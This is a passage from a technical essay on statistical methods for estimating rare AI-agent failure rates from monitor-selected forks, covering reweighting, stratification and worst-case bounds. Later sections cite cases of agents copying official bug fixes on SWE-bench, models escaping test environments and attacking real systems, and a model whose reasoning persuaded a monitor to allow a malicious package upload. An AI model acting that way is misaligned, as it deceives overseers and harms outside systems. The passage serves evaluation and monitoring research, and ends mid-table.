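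Owen describes a general version, the *defensive mixture*, which Hesterberg proposed in 1995. The evaluator draws a share α of the cases at random from the whole population and the rest by any rule that favours risky cases. No case can then count more than 1/α times its weight in a plain random sample. For rare failures, the variance is at most about 1/α times that of a random sample of the same size, so with α at one half, a useless monitor would at worst roughly double it.

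*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that remain valid when each choice depends on earlier results. In every round, the evaluator assigns a probability to each remaining case, with a small part of the total spread evenly over all of them, and draws one. A red-teamer who changes their mind as results come in could likewise express hunches as probabilities and let a computer draw the state to fork.

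Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for over a year. A safety model gives each item a risk score, and the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

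(number of views) × (score^γ + ε)

where ε is a small positive number that acts as the floor, and γ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If an item has no score yet, it receives the day's median, so new content stays within reach. A language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rules, and the estimate weights each item by one over its chance of being drawn. The risk score affects only the sampling and never counts as a verdict.

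When the draw used the risk score, the share of sampled items that broke the rules was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times higher in three policy areas than when it ignored the score, at the same labelling budget. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to show how the choice of γ affects precision. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Doubling γ to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%, but at γ = 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, which is wider than if the draw had ignored the score. When they made the risk score much worse at recognising violations, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. A poor monitor therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the selection probabilities are known.

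Such sampling saves more model runs when failures are more concentrated. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, estimated how often language models fail on school mathematics problems with about 100,000 variants each. Their method learned which variants cause failures, sampled those more often, mixed in 10% to 50% uniform draws, and reweighted. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. In that case, the model took a majority vote over 16 answers, and one number in the problem accounted for 81% of the failures. When the same model voted over 4 answers, the saving on that problem was 6%.

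Across all the published results with 10% uniform draws, the median saving was a little under threefold. Kim and colleagues report the best settings they tested, so anyone choosing settings in advance would probably save less.

The score that finds the most failures may also be the wrong one for estimating how common they are. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared selection methods on 17 models that classify code. Measures of a model's uncertainty were good at finding failures early, but features based on its internal representations gave more robust estimates of accuracy.

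### Estimating the selection probabilities

Often nobody recorded π(s), so the evaluator has to estimate it. If the monitor is a language model that gives varying answers, the evaluator can rerun it several times on each flagged state and count how often it flags the state again. This works well for visibly risky states, where ten reruns should produce about nine flags. For a quietly risky state, ten reruns will produce no flags 90% of the time, which makes the estimated π(s) zero and the weight infinite.

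States that are unlikely to be chosen need many more reruns. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) shows that with M reruns, the estimated weight is too high on average by a fraction of about (1 − π) ÷ (Mπ). Keeping this error to 5% for a state with π = 0.01 would take about 2,000 reruns. The evaluator can instead rerun the monitor until it flags the state again and use the number of reruns as the weight. This number averages exactly 1/π, but it varies a lot from state to state.

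Rerunning the monitor cannot help if it is deterministic or if a person chose the states. In those cases, the evaluator can fit a statistical model that uses a state's visible features to predict how likely the chooser was to pick it. The resulting weights are correct only if chosen and unchosen states with the same features fail equally often.

When this assumption is false, weighting can fail to correct the bias. In the earlier comparison, the monitor keyed to quiet risk flags 90% of quietly risky states and 1% of everything else. Suppose the evaluator's model includes whether the agent mentioned the credential but not whether it loaded the file. It then can't distinguish quietly risky states from ordinary ones, and assigns both a selection probability of 1.9%. The weighted estimate is 4.97%, 14 times the true rate and slightly worse than the unweighted estimate of 4.89%. The effective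 sample size is 1,882 out of 1,890, so this diagnostic would not reveal the error.

### A test with a known answer

Usually nobody can check whether fitted weights work, because the failure rate of the states left out is unknown. Pan and Pan studied a case in which that rate is known. They asked whether a language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, determines its answer, a property called faithfulness. Some evaluations measure faithfulness only on problems the model solved correctly.

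They generated 1,000 arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and gave each to the model GLM-5.3. They then gave it each problem again with one intermediate value changed, and checked whether it reached the new correct answer. A program computed the correct answers to both versions, so they could score faithfulness on every problem, including those the model first got wrong.

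| Problems | Number | Faithful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally correct | 515 | 299 | 58.1% |
| Originally wrong | 485 | 208 | 42.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 507 | 50.7% |

Keeping only the correct problems therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 10.4. The gap was also positive for the three other models that made mistakes, at 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smallest gaps could be due to chance.

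Pan and Pan then used the Hájek estimator to try to recover the 50.7% from the correctly solved problems alone. They estimated each problem's chance of being solved from its number of editable steps, which ranged from 1 to 11.

| Method | Estimated faithfulness | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 58.1% | 0% |
| Smooth curve (logistic regression) | 56.4% | 23% |
| Separate rate for each number of steps | 55.5% | 34% |
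| True value | 50.7% | 100% |

The weights looked reasonable. With the smooth curve, the largest was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. They failed because the number of steps explains only part of the connection between being correct and being faithful. For example, among the 123 problems with eight editable steps, the model was faithful on 50.0% of those it had solved but only 41.5% overall. Weights that depend only on the number of steps cannot correct for differences between problems with the same number of steps.

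This result comes from one model on one kind of problem, and the weights used a single feature. Weights based on a richer set of features might have removed more of the gap. But an evaluator with only the 515 correct problems could not have told whether the weights had removed a quarter of the bias or all of it.

### Adding predictions

If an evaluator can cheaply predict the failure probability of every state, including those that nobody forked, the predictions can make a weighted estimate more precise. Let m(s) be the prediction for state s. The estimate starts with the average prediction and then uses the forks to correct it:

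estimate = (Σ m(s) over all states + Σ (p̂(s) − m(s)) ÷ π(s) over chosen states) ÷ N

If the selection probabilities are correct and the evaluator made the predictions without using the fork results, this estimate is right on average, however inaccurate the predictions are. An estimate from the predictions alone would be biased whenever they are wrong on average.

Suppose that in the running example a model predicts failure probabilities of 15% for visibly risky states, 5% for quietly risky ones and zero for ordinary ones. All three are too low, and together they imply 200 failures. The weighted corrections add 50, 50 and 49, for a total of 349. With many forks per state, using the predictions halves the standard error, from 0.032 to 0.016 percentage points. With one fork per state, the standard error barely changes, because most of it then comes from random variation in fork outcomes, which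 the model cannot predict.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues show that predictions can reduce the variance to as little as 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the weighted estimate and the correction based on the predictions. A correlation of 0.9 removes up to 81% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 up to 25%. Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise, so the method multiplies the predictions by an adjustable factor. In typical conditions, a factor of 1 helps if the correlation is above 0.5, and a factor of 0.5 helps if it is above 0.25.

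Statisticians call this type of estimator *doubly robust* because it can be right as long as either the selection probabilities or the predictions are correct. With the monitor keyed to quiet risk, the fitted weights alone gave an estimate of 4.97%. If the evaluator also had accurate predictions for each kind of state, the corrections would average zero whatever the weights, and the estimate would be 0.349%.

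But the predictions and the weights often fail together, because evaluators tend to build both from the same features. If the predictions also cannot distinguish quietly risky states from ordinary ones, the estimate is 4.97% again. In Pan and Pan's test, using the number of steps both to predict faithfulness and to set the weights would have given 55.5%, the same as the weights alone.

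## Sampling flagged and unflagged states separately

Before forking any states, an evaluator can set the probability of selecting each one. The simplest way is *stratified sampling*, which divides the states into groups (*strata*), such as flagged and unflagged, and draws a random sample from each. OpenAI's proposal to replay more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely could be done this way.

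### The procedure

1. Run the monitor on every candidate state and record its score.
2. Fix the strata before seeing any fork outcomes.
3. Decide how many states to take from each stratum, and have a computer draw them at random.
4. Fork these states and calculate the failure rate in each stratum.
5. Multiply each rate by the stratum's share of all states, and add up the results.

If stratum h contains N_h of the N states, and p̂_h is the failure rate in its forks, then

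stratified estimate = Σ (N_h ÷ N) × p̂_h

This gives the same estimate as weighting each state by one over its chance of being drawn, so the estimate is right on average for any monitor.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

variance = Σ (N_h ÷ N)² × S_h² ÷ n_h

where n_h is the number of states drawn from the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation, or spread, of the outcomes within it. With one fork per state, each outcome is 0 or 1, so S_h is √(r(1 − r)) for a stratum with failure rate r.

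In the running example, the monitor flags 1,890 states, which fail 9.60% of the time. The other 98,110 fail 0.171% of the time. The standard deviation of the failure outcome is 0.295 among flagged states and 0.041 among unflagged ones.

### Where to spend the forks

For a fixed number of forks, the variance is lowest when each stratum's sample is proportional to its size times its spread:

n_h ∝ N_h × S_h

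Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. Flagged states have about seven times the spread of unflagged ones, but there are 52 times as many unflagged states, so only about 12% of the forks should go to flagged states. The table compares ways of using 1,000 forks, with one fork per state.

| Design | Flagged states | Unflagged states | Standard error (percentage points) |
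|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 19 | about 981 | 0.186 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 19 | 981 | 0.182 |
| Neyman allocation | 121 | 879 | 0.146 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 0.183 |
| Mostly flagged | 800 | 200 | 0.287 |

Splitting the forks evenly is barely better than ignoring the monitor, and putting 800 forks on flagged states is much worse. With an even split, one extra failure raises the estimate by 0.004 percentage points if it is among the flagged forks and by 0.196 points if it is among the unflagged forks, which account for 98% of the variance.

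The gain from the best split is moderate. A simple random sample would need about 1,640 forks to match it. Even if the company knew the failure rate of flagged states exactly and spent all 1,000 forks on unflagged ones, the standard error would still be 0.128 points.

If forks from some strata take more compute, the best sample size for stratum h is proportional to N_h × S_h ÷ √c_h, where c_h is the compute per fork. If unflagged forks take four times as much compute as flagged ones, for example because their runs have longer to go, the best share of forks for flagged states rises from 12% to 22%.

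Flagged states are still the better choice for debugging. Under Neyman allocation, the 121 flagged forks would produce about 12 failures, and the 879 unflagged forks would produce one or two.

### Learning the spread from a pilot

Neyman allocation requires the spread in each stratum, which nobody knows in advance. The usual solution is to run a few pilot forks from every stratum, estimate the spreads, and use those estimates to allocate the remaining forks. The estimates can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Ten pilot forks from unflagged states will show no failures 98% of the time, so their estimated spread will be zero. Applying the formula literally would then send all the remaining forks to flagged states.

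Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, found that rules that rely on a small pilot can be more than ten times less efficient than the best allocation. Their method accounts for uncertainty about each stratum's spread. Before each sample, it randomly draws a plausible spread for every stratum, given the data so far, and samples where those values imply the largest gain. A stratum with little data sometimes gets a high value, so the method keeps returning to it. In a test with yes-or-no outcomes, it came within about 15% of the best possible efficiency.

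*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a simpler fix, adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot of ten. In the running example, a pilot with no failures would then give unflagged states an estimated failure rate of 4.5%. This is far too high, but overestimating the rate is safer than underestimating it. If the flagged pilot had one failure, about 3% of the remaining forks would go to flagged states, and the standard error would be about 0.16 points.

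Pooling the pilot with the later forks can also bias the estimate. Suppose the company forks 100 unflagged states and adds 900 more only if at least one of the 100 fails. Usually none fail, so the company stops with an estimate of zero. When it continues, the extra forks dilute the failures that made it continue. The pooled failure rate averages 0.041%, about a quarter of the true 0.171%.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, avoid this bias by fixing the pilot's weight before the evaluation starts and always running at least one new attempt on every task in the second stage. The estimates from both stages are then right on average, and so is their weighted average.

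Their problem is slightly different because they divide repeated attempts among a fixed set of benchmark tasks rather than sampling the tasks. An evaluator who forks every flagged state must likewise choose how many forks to give each one. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, with 8 to 64 attempts per task, their method reduced the variance by 12.8% to 33.6% on average compared with giving every task the same number of attempts. Knowing each task's true success rate would have reduced it by about 60%, so the method lost much of the possible reduction because it had to learn which tasks needed more attempts.

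### When the unflagged forks show no failures

With an even split, the 500 unflagged forks will show no failures 43% of the time, although nearly half of all failures come from unflagged states. When that happens, the estimate will be about 0.18%, roughly half the true rate. The standard confidence interval will be about 0.13% to 0.23%, because the formula assigns zero variance to the unflagged stratum. Bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, does not help, because every resample of 500 forks with no failures also has no failures.

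A better approach is to calculate how high the failure rate could be before a clean result would be surprising. If the rate is r, the chance of n clean forks is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. That value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean forks, a result known as the *rule of three*. For 500 clean forks, the limit is 0.6%. With the flagged states' contribution of about 0.18%, the overall rate could be as high as roughly 0.77%, more than four times the estimate.

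Testing against a low limit requires many forks. Suppose the company wants to show that unflagged states add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Since these states make up 98.1% of the population, it needs n forks without a failure, where 0.981 × 3/n = 0.0001, so n is about 29,400. The agent in the example would almost certainly fail this test, because that many forks would produce about 50 failures. Even an agent with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit would show at least one failure in about a quarter of such tests.

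These limits assume that the evaluator detects every failure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates that showing that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain a given flaw requires 59 clean transcripts with a perfect grader and 119 with one that misses half of the flaws. In the running example, a judge that missed half of the failures would raise the requirement from 29,400 forks to about 58,900. This calculation also assumes that people check every failure the judge reports. If the judge wrongly reported a failure in one fork in a thousand, they would have about 59 false alarms to rule out.

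### More forks per state or more states

Results vary partly because some states are more dangerous than others, and partly because forks from the same state can end differently. For a stratum with n_h states and k forks from each,

variance of the failure rate ≈ (B + V ÷ k) ÷ n_h

Here B is the variance of p(s) between states, and V is the average of p(s)(1 − p(s)), the variance between forks from the same state. Extra forks per state reduce only the V term, while extra states reduce both terms, so for a fixed total number of forks, one per state is best. In the running example, ten forks from each of 100 states would give a standard error of 0.194 points even with the best split between strata, compared with 0.146 for one fork from each of 1,000 states.

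Several forks per state make sense when states are expensive to restore, for instance because someone has to rebuild the files by re-running a long list of commands. The best number is

k = √((cost of restoring a state ÷ cost of a fork) × (V ÷ B))

If restoring a state takes as much compute as running one fork, this gives about three forks per state for both flagged and unflagged states. If restoring takes ten times as much, it gives about nine forks per flagged state and eleven per unflagged state.

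These numbers are fairly high because most of the variance in the example is between forks from the same state (89% for flagged states and 92% for unflagged ones). This is typical of rare failures where even a risky state usually ends well, but other measurements can differ. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variation among repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for only 10.56% to 33.70% of the total variance. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), which scored the utility of responses, found a share of 25%. When results vary this much between prompts, repeating each prompt is a poor use of the budget unless new ones are expensive.

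The rule of three assumes independent observations, so it is also less reliable when several forks come from the same state. If the 500 unflagged forks came from 50 states with ten forks each, the chance of seeing no failures would rise from 43% to 54%. In the extreme case where each state either always fails or never does, the 500 forks would give only as much information as 50 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 6% instead of 0.6%.

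### Choosing the strata

Monitors often produce a score, so the evaluator can use more than two strata. Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged states have middling scores, and these include all 100 of the visibly risky states that the monitor missed and 80% of the quietly risky ones. Treating them as a third stratum would reduce the standard error from 0.146 to 0.118 points, or achieve the original standard error with about a third fewer forks. Two thirds of the forks would still go to the states with the lowest scores.

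If middling scores were unrelated to risk, the extra stratum would not make sampling more efficient. This could easily happen with risky states that look ordinary, because the monitor leaves them unflagged when it detects nothing unusual. Searching the logs for loaded credential files would probably be more useful than dividing the same score again.

Asgari and colleagues used 200 test cases and Neyman allocation to estimate the accuracy of models that detect duplicated code. When they based the strata on the model's confidence, the typical error was 4.7 percentage points, nearly twice the 2.5 points from simple random sampling. When they based the strata on how unusual each input looked in the model's internal representations, it was 1.9 points. Neyman allocation should do at least about as well as random sampling if the spread within each stratum is known, so the confidence-based strata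 probably did poorly because those spreads were misjudged.

Many small strata also make the estimate for each one less precise. If the 500 clean forks were spread evenly over ten strata, the upper limit for each would be 6%.

The evaluator must not use the fork outcomes to draw the boundaries between strata. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 states from a log of 100,000 produces three failures, an estimated failure rate of 0.3%. If the evaluator then puts exactly those three states in their own stratum, that stratum has a failure rate of 100% but makes up only 3 in 100,000 states. The other stratum has no observed failures, so the new overall estimate is 0.003%. Moving a score threshold until it separates the failures from the other states has a milder form of the same effect. To learn the strata from data, the evaluator can use one batch of forks to choose them and a fresh batch to estimate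 the rate.

### Combining strata with unequal sampling

Stratified sampling can also give cases within a stratum unequal chances of selection. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) sample each stratum in proportion to its size, but within each stratum they favour cases that a score marks as likely errors. They then weight the results to correct for this preference. They avoid Neyman allocation because estimating the spread within each stratum would itself require many labelled cases.

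The tests of the method used classifiers, where the expensive step is getting a correct label rather than running a fork. The table shows how many times more labels a simple random sample would need to match the method's precision.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Unequal sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
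| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |

The industrial classifier, with 342,035 cases, is closest to the running example in size and failure rate. Its sixfold saving is much larger than the 1.6-fold saving from Neyman allocation with two strata, probably because a continuous score separates cases more finely than a flag does. Combining the methods also protected against a poor score. On the breast cancer data, unequal sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it clearly better.

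Combining strata with unequal sampling does not always do better than unequal sampling alone. With 2,500 labels from the industrial classifier, unequal sampling alone did slightly better, though the difference is well within the margin of error. With 80 labels on another set of handwritten digits, the saving was 3.44-fold for unequal sampling alone and 2.20-fold with strata. The published table also shows configurations selected from a larger search, so someone who had to choose the strata and the score in advance might save less.

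### Partial verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call *partial verification bias*. Doctors usually send patients for a biopsy when a screening test is positive, and rarely when it is negative. A study that counts only patients with biopsies therefore leaves out most of the cancers the test missed, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

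Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. For each scan result, Begg and Greenes apply the cancer rate among biopsied patients to all patients with that result, as the stratified estimator does. This gives 66.7 detected cancers out of 116.7, a sensitivity of 57%. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports that the same correction lowered the sensitivity from 97% to 86% in real data on breast cytology.

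Someone evaluating agents could make the same mistake when judging a monitor. If they forked 500 flagged and 500 unflagged states, about 48 of the 49 expected failures would come from flagged states, so the monitor would seem to catch 98% of failures. Weighting by stratum size gives the true figure of 52%.

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, whether a patient gets a biopsy does not depend on whether they have the disease. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms, the cancer rate among them would overstate the rate among the other 360. The same would happen if a red-teamer chose which unflagged states to fork. If they chose 100, of which 10 were quietly risky and the rest ordinary, the failure rate in that sample would be about 1.0% instead of 0.171%. The stratified estimate of the overall rate would then be 1.2%,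 more than three times the true rate.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected estimate can depend on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of 435 women that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

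*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends following up a random sample of people with negative results, which avoids much of this bias. This is hard in practice. In the paper's own prostate cancer study, only one of the 221 men who were negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and he had it because separate software had spotted a lesion. The correction would have to use this one man, who was not chosen at random, to represent the other 220. Doctors have good reasons not to do invasive biopsies on healthy people, but forking a harmless-looking state in a sandbox requires only computing time and grading.

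Mohl and colleagues sampled both flagged and unflagged transcripts when they tested language models that scan agent transcripts for flaws in benchmarks. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people review 25 of each. One scanner, based on GPT-5.4, looked for tasks with ambiguous answer formats. It caught 14 of the 20 flawed transcripts in the reviewed sample, or 70%. But the six it missed represented many more unreviewed transcripts, and weighting for this lowered the estimate to 25%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 51%. The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true figure could be even lower.

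## States that had no chance of being chosen

Reweighting lets a few chosen states stand in for many similar ones. If π(s) is zero, the state never enters the sample, and no other state's weight makes up for it. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate then averages

(Σ p(s) over states with π(s) > 0) ÷ N

which leaves out every failure from the remaining states. The states with π(s) above zero are the *support* of the selection rule.

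If evaluators fork only flagged states, no formula can recover an agent's overall failure rate from the results. Two agents could behave identically from flagged states, while from unflagged states one never fails and the other always does. Evaluators would get the same results for both agents, so any formula would give the same estimate. With the running example's numbers, the true rates would be 0.18% and 98.3%.

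A tiny selection probability is hardly better than zero. If each of the 98,110 unflagged states had a one-in-a-million chance of selection, the sample would contain none of them about 91% of the time.

### How states lose their chance

One common cause is that the monitor has a blind spot and nobody audits a random sample of the states it leaves unflagged. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes how some agents on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software bugs, looked up the official repair in the project's version history and copied it. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such a lookup, it called the lookup "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

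Sometimes nobody records the flags that reviewers would use to choose transcripts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used turned off both the filters and the logging of anything the filters would have flagged for eleven months. The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read the 62 that came from neither Anthropic's own teams nor red-teaming exercises, plus 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But an ordinary contractor's conversation had no chance of being read if Sonnet 5 failed to flag it.

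The blog rud.is (2026) describes another incident, in which Anthropic could not confirm part of its account because it had no monitoring record to check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company's offline monitoring, which reviews runs after they happen, now covers "most other forms" of internal agent use, so some use is still not covered. Privacy rules can also keep states from being chosen. For example, OpenAI's deployment simulation left out users who had not agreed to this use of their data.

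A monitor that stops runs keeps later states out of the log. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its released models would have reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of the runs in which its models attacked real systems. A single flagged turn is enough to end a session, while the actual runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. A log of blocked sessions would therefore contain none of the later decisions that made these incidents serious. This does not matter when estimating the failure rate with the monitor in place. To estimate the rate without it, a researcher can fork from the point where the monitor stopped the run, if that state was saved.

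People who pick states by hand rarely record which states they passed over. If a red-teamer browses some folders of logs and forks 100 states, nobody can later tell whether an unchosen state was nearly chosen or was in a folder the red-teamer never opened.

### Manski's worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski proposed finding the range of answers that fit the data without assuming anything about the missing cases. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives the example he used in 1989. A researcher wants to know how likely a homeless person is to have a home six months later, but cannot find everyone again. The estimate is lowest if none of the missing people have a home and highest if all of them do.

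For an agent, this gives

lowest rate = share forked × failure rate among forked

highest rate = lowest rate + share not forked

*Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026) applies the same formula to yes-or-no outcomes in hospital patients. In the running example, the lowest possible rate is 1.89% × 9.60%, or 0.18%, and the highest is 0.18% + 98.11%, or 98.3%. With one fork per flagged state, sampling error reduces the lower bound to about 0.16%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the distance between the bounds always equals the share of cases nobody observed. Extra forks from flagged states therefore do not narrow it.

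The lower bound is still useful. If the company had decided not to release an agent that fails in more than 0.1% of runs, forks from flagged states would be enough to reject this one, though they could never be enough to approve it.

Without assumptions about the unflagged states, results from flagged states may not show whether a new version fails less often overall. Suppose a repair halves the failure rate of flagged states. The overall failure rate could have fallen by as much as 98.2 percentage points or risen by as much as 98.0. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that worst-case bounds on an effect often include zero. In 1953, the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers, but gave them up because they were often very wide.

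Even a small gap in the records matters when failures are rare. Suppose the company measured all 100,000 logged runs perfectly and found 349 failures, but another 1,000 runs went unrecorded. The failure rate over all 101,000 runs could be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.34%. If the company does not know how many runs went unrecorded, it cannot calculate an upper bound below 100%.

Reporting only the bounds would also hide useful information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends reporting the estimate for the measurable group alongside the bounds for everyone, since an effect can be well established in that group even when the bounds are wide. The company should report that flagged states fail 9.60% of the time, along with the range of 0.18% to 98.3% for all states.

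### Narrowing the range with an assumption

The upper bound is 98.3% only if the agent fails from every unflagged state, which is implausible. It seems reasonable to assume that the agent fails no more often from unflagged states than from flagged ones, which lowers the bound to 9.60%.

The assumption is sometimes false. In an earlier variation of the example, the monitor mostly flagged harmless states full of error messages, and the flagged states failed 0.057% of the time. The assumption would cap the overall failure rate at 0.057%, but the true rate is 0.349%. Forking only flagged states would not reveal this error.

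A stronger assumption is that unflagged states fail at the same rate as flagged ones, which statisticians call *missing at random*. This assumption replaces the range with a single number, which would be 9.60% in the example. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that it may also make the result much less credible.

### How much hidden selection would overturn a conclusion

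A *sensitivity analysis* starts from the conclusion someone wants to draw and asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn it. Let r be the failure rate of unflagged states. Then

overall failure rate = 0.181% + 98.11% × r

Suppose the company wants to claim that the overall failure rate is below some limit. For each limit, the table shows the highest r compatible with the claim. It also shows the ratio this r requires between the failure rates of flagged and unflagged states.

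| Claimed limit on the overall rate | Highest failure rate for unflagged states | Flagged states must fail at least this many times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.91% | 2 |
| 1% | 0.83% | 12 |
| 0.5% | 0.32% | 30 |
| 0.2% | 0.019% | 509 |

The true ratio is 56, so the first three claims are correct and the last is false. The company cannot measure this ratio from the forks, but it is easier to debate whether a ratio of 30 is plausible than whether the monitor is "good enough".

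As with Meng's correlation ρ, the best evidence would come from a previous version of the agent. If its ratio was 56, the 0.5% claim would hold unless the ratio fell by almost half in the new version. A drop that large is possible, since the ratio is only 2.4 in the earlier example where the new version had become safer in visibly risky states and more dangerous in quietly risky ones.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) gives a more general version that sets a lower and an upper limit on the strength of hidden selection. If both limits are 1, there is no hidden selection, and the result is a single number. If they are 0 and infinity, the result is Manski's worst case. An evaluator can start with both limits at 1, gradually widen them, and report the limits at which the conclusion no longer holds.

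### Anthropic's search for internet access

Anthropic's search of its own transcripts shows how a whole set of runs can lose its chance of being chosen. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic looked for similar cases among its cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April.

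To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. One of the runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000. Anthropic could not have learned about the January incident by reweighting those runs, because the run where it happened was not among them.

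Anthropic then ran the broad scan mentioned earlier, which covered 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cyber evaluations and training runs. In a second stage, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Coverage is much better, but the remaining 472 million transcripts never reached the second stage. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, although Anthropic already knew about them when it set up the scan. Even if the four had been a random sample of such incidents, finding all four would be compatible with a scan that catches only 47% of them.

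Random sampling of the other transcripts would have been an impractical way to find more incidents. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random million of the 481 million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. To rule out ten further incidents with 95% confidence, reviewers would have had to read 26% of the remaining transcripts, or about 122 million.

A random draw could have tested whether the search covered the right runs. Internet access is far more common than an attack, and one can check for it separately. Suppose the missed runs with internet access made up 1% of the evaluation runs outside the original 141,006. A random draw of 300 of those outside runs, checked against network logs, would have had a 95% chance of including at least one with internet access. Anthropic could then have searched for the others in July instead of coming across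 them in August.

Reading a random sample also gives an upper bound on how common less dramatic problems are. If people closely read 3,000 transcripts chosen at random from the 472 million and found no trace of some behaviour, it would probably be present in fewer than 0.1% of the full set, which could still be nearly 472,000 transcripts.

### Reasoning that persuades the monitor

Anthropic also tested whether its newer offline monitors, which read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, would have caught the first three incidents. They would have caught two but probably missed the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, because they flagged only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as allowed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only messages, tool calls and tool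 results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not work in every case. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it caused. When the monitor was given only the actions and their results, it flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and fork any state that either version flags. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

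The Mythos 5 case shows a problem with using such a monitor to choose states. An agent that convinces itself to take a harmful action can also convince the monitor not to flag it, so π(s) may be close to zero in some of the states where p(s) is high.

### When one monitor chooses and grades

Evaluators often use the same language model, or two similar ones, to choose states and to judge whether the forks failed. They then miss failures that the model cannot recognise, first when choosing states and again when judging the forks.

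Suppose the monitor in the running example also grades the forks. It detects 90% of failures that start from visibly risky states and 1% of other failures, and it raises no false alarms. The table compares four ways of estimating the overall failure rate. When the monitor chooses which states to fork, the evaluators multiply the failure rate of flagged states by the share of states flagged.

| States chosen by | Forks graded by | Estimated overall failure rate |
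|---|---|---|
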